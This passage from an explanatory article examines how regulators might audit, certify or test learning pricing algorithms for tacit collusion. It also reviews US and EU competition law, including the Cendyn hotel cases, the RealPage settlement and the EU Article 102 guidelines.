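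For the same reason, a failure doesn't establish that a seller intended to collude or had an agreement with anyone. A seller can fail even by pricing too low. If a seller with no costs charges 1.2 while its rival charges 1.5625, its regret is 0.13, and a higher cost would not reduce it. The 2025 paper accepts that sellers who don't optimise will fail, but argues that this matters little because good algorithms are readily available and using a bad one is unlikely to serve a reasonable business purpose. That argument is weaker for low prices, because a new seller may deliberately give up profit to attract customers, and making this illegal would hurt the buyers the rule was meant to protect. A regulator could avoid this by counting only the regret that a seller could have removed by lowering its price.

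Passing the audit also doesn't rule out an agreement. Two sellers could secretly agree to price as though their costs were 0.83, and both would pass if the regulator considered that cost plausible. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept this limitation because sellers who set prices by hand can do the same. They aim only to turn the new problems that algorithms create into the old one of detecting a cartel whose prices look competitive.

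## Testing algorithms before use, and what competition law can do with the result

A regret audit can start only after buyers have paid the prices it examines. A regulator could instead inspect the pricing program before a seller uses it. The regulator could read the program's learning rule and check it against a convergence theorem, or switch learning off and test how the program sets prices in a simulated market.

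### Certifying a class of learning rules

A regulator could approve a class of learning rules that provably reach the competitive price, such as gradient learning on a single price or the domination-avoiding learners of Nisan and Zerah. An inspector would certify that a seller's program belongs to the class and that its market meets the conditions that the proof assumes.

| Condition | What the inspector checks | What can happen if it fails |
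|---|---|---|
| Objective | The program maximises its own seller's profit in the current period | A program that counts later profit can learn that price cuts bring retaliation |
| Memory | Which past prices affect the next price, and whether the program came with a trained strategy | Gradient learners that adjust whole strategies can settle on the grim trigger |
| Exploration | Price tests are independent of other sellers' tests and don't fade too early | Tests that coincide make buyers look less sensitive to price |
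| Rivals' rules | Every seller's program belongs to an approved class | A rival that matches every price leads a gradient learner to the monopoly price |
| Demand | Demand has the shape the theorem assumes | Under all-or-nothing demand, domination-avoiding learners can keep prices high |
| Time horizon | The size and frequency of price updates | Prices may stay high for years before they converge |

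Very small differences in the code can change the final price. In the linear market, a gradient learner follows the slope of its own profit, 2.5 − 2p1 + 0.4p2, and its price ends at 1.5625. If a supplier that serves both sellers programs the learner to follow the slope of their joint profit instead, the 0.4 becomes 0.8 and the price ends at 2.083.

The inspector also has to check that the algorithm meets all the conditions of one particular theorem. For example, remembering the rival's last price is harmless in a domination-avoiding learner, which ignores later profit, but it can help a Q-learning program collude.

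A certificate would need a time limit too. The convergence theorem covers steps of 0.1/n, but with those steps, two sellers that start at the monopoly price would need about 340 million updates, or over 900,000 years at one update a day, to come within 0.02 of the competitive price.

To do this, the inspector needs every seller's source code, settings, starting values and a list of the data its program uses, along with at least a rough estimate of demand. The certificate then stays valid while the program learns, because the theorem covers the learning. It would lapse if the supplier changed the software, an uncertified rival entered the market or the shape of demand changed.

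### Testing frozen policies

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest using their tests of frozen Q-learning programs as a standard before deployment. The tests are meant to show whether a program has a strategy for keeping prices high or coordinates only with the program it trained with.

Suppose a frozen program in the linear market charges 1.9 if its rival charged at least 1.9 in the last period, and 1.5625 otherwise. The auditor has to discover this rule.

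The auditor first scripts a rival that charges 1.9, cuts its price to 1.63 for one period and then returns to 1.9. The program being tested lowers its price by 0.34, whereas a seller that always charged the best reply to its rival's last price would lower its price by 0.05. If the scripted rival instead raises its price to 2.083, the program keeps charging 1.9. Most of the Q-learning programs in the study lowered their prices after both cuts and rises.

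The auditor can use other scripted rivals to test whether the program exploits a seller that always charges a high price, and whether it keeps its own price low for as long as a rival undercuts it. The auditor can also pair the program with programs from other training runs. Low prices in this test wouldn't rule out a punishment strategy, because the example program would punish a rival that had learned to charge 1.8.

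The most informative test is to calculate the rival's most profitable plan against the frozen program. Here, if the rival's discount factor is above 0.34, no plan earns more than staying at 1.9. The auditor can establish this from the program's responses and an estimate of demand, without seeing the code or knowing what software the rival uses.

If an algorithm chooses among 15 prices and remembers one period, the auditor needs only 225 queries to map its whole policy. If the price also depends on the day of the week and ten levels of stock, the number of queries rises to 15,750. For a neural network with many continuous inputs, the auditor can test only a sample and could miss a profitable price cut or a harsh punishment.

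The test result applies only to the version the auditor froze, because rematched programs can start coordinating again if they keep learning. If this takes 40,000 periods, an annual test might be enough for a program that changes its price hourly, but a program that changes its price every minute goes through 40,000 periods in about 28 days.

### Harrington's proposed ban

Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, proposes a per se ban on certain pricing algorithms, which would let courts use such findings. In his definition, collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment. He argues that courts need evidence that firms communicated because nobody can observe such a scheme inside a manager's head. With a pricing program, however, an investigator can examine the strategy directly.

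An investigator could prove a violation by reading the code or by entering data and recording the resulting prices. Reading the code works well for programs that estimate demand and then choose the best price. Harrington would look for a program that considers how its own price will affect rivals' future prices when setting that price. In Q-learning, the investigator can read the strategy from the table. Deep neural networks are too complex to read, so the investigator would have to enter data, perhaps varying only rivals' prices across a representative sample of demand conditions.

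By the time anyone tests the program, it may price differently from the version that raised suspicion a year earlier. Requiring firms to keep dated copies would solve this problem but add to their compliance costs.

Harrington leaves the list of prohibited properties to future research. A ban on any response to rivals' past prices would be too broad, since competing sellers also respond to them. To compare possible definitions, he divides the chance that a collusive program falls under the ban by the chance that a competitive one does. In an invented example where 2% of all programs are collusive, a definition that covers 90% of collusive programs and 5% of competitive ones has a ratio of 18, and only 27% of the programs it covers are collusive. A broader definition that covers 99% of collusive programs and 30% of competitive ones has a ratio of 3.3, and only 6% of the programs it covers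 are collusive.

Harrington expects a good definition exists, because pricing software doesn't need to punish rivals to provide its legitimate benefits, such as estimating demand, adjusting quickly to market conditions and tailoring prices to customers. Random price tests and personalised prices may even make collusion harder.

His ban would not cover every cause of high prices. He says that sellers whose demand models leave out rivals are not colluding, because no punishment sustains their prices. The same reasoning would exempt programs with linked estimation errors. Whether the ban covers Q-learning depends on how a legislature defines punishment. Most of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested made a one-period price cut unprofitable, but almost all left some other deviation profitable. A definition that requires punishment to deter every deviation could therefore exempt most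 of the programs that prompted the concern.

### Why separate learning is generally lawful in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), Judge McKee explains that a plaintiff must show some form of agreement, such as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Similar prices alone are not enough, because in a market with few sellers, each may avoid cutting its price simply because it expects the others to match the cut. Courts therefore look for "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, behaviour that would make no sense in a competitive market, or signs of a traditional conspiracy.

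Harrington argues that two managers who separately install learning software have made no such commitment, even if their programs later learn collusive strategies. He quotes Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, who wrote that this kind of interdependent pricing is lawful, though undesirable, because courts have no workable remedy. They cannot order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. Harrington replies that firms can program software to follow such an order. With Q-learning, for instance, a court could require a discount factor of zero, although estimation errors could still keep prices high.

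Two federal appeals courts have ruled on hotels that use pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Judge Bea, 2025), decided by the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. Guests claimed that room prices rose after the hotels licensed the software and that the hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. But they had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another, and did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

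The court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that the licences left every hotel free to set its own prices and didn't reduce its incentive to compete. Bea added that even knowingly copying a competitor's decision to buy the software would not violate Section 1 without an agreement. He left open what would happen if a supplier shared confidential data among its customers or if a hotel gave the supplier binding control over prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

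In July 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and neighbouring states, allowed a similar case against casino-hotels in Atlantic City to proceed. In this case the guests did allege an agreement. According to their complaint, each hotel gave the software current, non-public prices and occupancy figures, knew that its competitors did the same, and received recommendations based on the combined data. They also alleged that the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations and that staff needed special permission to override one.

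The guests allege that the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. The court found it particularly suspicious that casino-hotels would accept more empty rooms, because that also means fewer gamblers. It held that the allegations made a price-fixing agreement plausible, and that hotels can fix prices even if they sometimes depart from them. The guests still have to prove their case.

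The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the cases involved the same supplier and acceptance rate but differed mainly in the alleged agreement and the combined data. Neither ruling makes it illegal for two separate programs to learn to keep prices high. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would probably also protect sellers whose shared software runs their price tests at the same time, as long as the sellers had no agreement and shared no confidential data. Such tests could raise the price to 1.86 in the linear market.

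Federal officials also focus on data. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that Daniel Glad of the Justice Department told companies in a September speech to find out what data enter their pricing tools, where the results go and whether the tools pool competitors' non-public information. He noted that the Atlantic City ruling came at an early stage of a civil case, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof of an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

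### Rules for shared software

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, proposed in November 2025, follows the same approach by barring RealPage's rental software from using competitors' current non-public data to set rents. The department has also pursued landlords that used the software, and Morrison Foerster reports a further proposed settlement with a large landlord in the third quarter of 2026. These settlements bind only the companies that sign them. Their limits on pooled data would also not affect a landlord whose program learned from its own records and publicly advertised rents.

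California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to any industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting its prices. It also makes conspiracy cases easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A learning program that two sellers bought independently could meet the definition, but the sellers would not break the law without a conspiracy or coercion.

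New York's 2025 law covers only rental housing but goes further there. It treats a landlord as having made an unlawful agreement if the landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents using software that collects data from several owners or managers and recommends rents to them. A tenant or prosecutor therefore doesn't have to prove a separate agreement between landlords. The law would still not cover a landlord's own program that learned to set rents without such a service, even if it learned to punish neighbouring landlords for cutting rents.

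### Concerted practices and collective dominance in Europe

EU law has a broader concept of coordination. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate to reduce the uncertainty of competing, without a formal agreement. But the EU's Court of Justice allows each firm to adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do. It has held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if no other explanation is plausible.

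Article 101 can cover coordination through a shared platform. In the Eturas case of 2016, the administrator of a travel-booking system sent agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The court held that any agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless it distanced itself from the message. When two programs learn separately from public prices, their owners have no comparable contact, so Article 101 probably doesn't apply.

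Article 102 prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), published in September, confirm that collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination without any agreement or corporate link. The Commission has to consider four factors:

- whether the firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate
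- whether they can observe departures from it
- whether a credible deterrent exists
- whether competitors or customers could undermine the coordination

Separate learning programs could meet all four conditions, so this part of EU law could apply to them. The European Commission says that authorities have rarely enforced Article 102 against tacit coordination, but that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. It notes that algorithms can make rivals' behaviour easier to observe, and that those supplied by platforms or third parties can help even dissimilar firms coordinate.

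Frozen-policy tests could provide direct evidence of the deterrent. The European Commission doesn't need to show that a firm threatened its rivals or that a price war took place. The prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough. The program that drops from 1.9 to 1.5625 would fit this description well. Programs with linked estimation errors are a harder case, because a rival's ordinary learning can deter a price cut without any punishment strategy. The Commission also describes firms that are aware of how rivals would respond, so a court would have to decide whether what a program has learned counts as its owner's awareness.

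Even then, dominance is lawful, and the authority must also prove an abuse. These guidelines cover only conduct that excludes competitors, such as selling below cost to drive out a new seller. The European Commission states that its principles for establishing dominance also apply to excessive prices, but it doesn't explain there when a price is excessive. Two sellers whose learning programs set a price of 1.9 could therefore be collectively dominant without breaking the law.

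### Should the law require an agreement?

The case for acting even when firms have made no agreement is that buyers pay the same high price either way. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* argues that the Las Vegas ruling exempts an increasingly common practice from scrutiny, even though experts agree that shared pricing software can raise prices. Breyer's objection is weaker for software, because a court can order specific changes to a program and check that the firm has made them.

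The argument against a broad rule is that it could deter firms from using software that helps them compete. Bea gives the example of hotels that hire the same market-research firm. They may all improve their services and charge more as a result, but they still compete for guests. If the law stopped them from sharing a supplier, some would have to use a worse one or go without. In the Atlantic City case, the International Center for Law & Economics asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same formulas in Excel. The Third Circuit took the concern seriously but considered pooling confidential data very different. Research by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, also cited in the case, found that better demand forecasts can make firms more tempted to undercut one another when demand is high.

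The risk of deterring useful software is greatest if the law penalises high prices alone. A seller cannot easily tell in advance whether its program will end up charging 1.5625 or 1.9, and its rivals' programs affect the result. A ban on specific properties, as Harrington proposes, would at least let a firm test its software before using it. Damages add to the risk, because successful private plaintiffs under the Sherman Act can recover three times their losses, and a wrong verdict could be very expensive for a competitive seller. A regulator could reduce this risk by only requiring the firm to change a program that fails the test, but buyers would then get no compensation for the high prices they had already paid.
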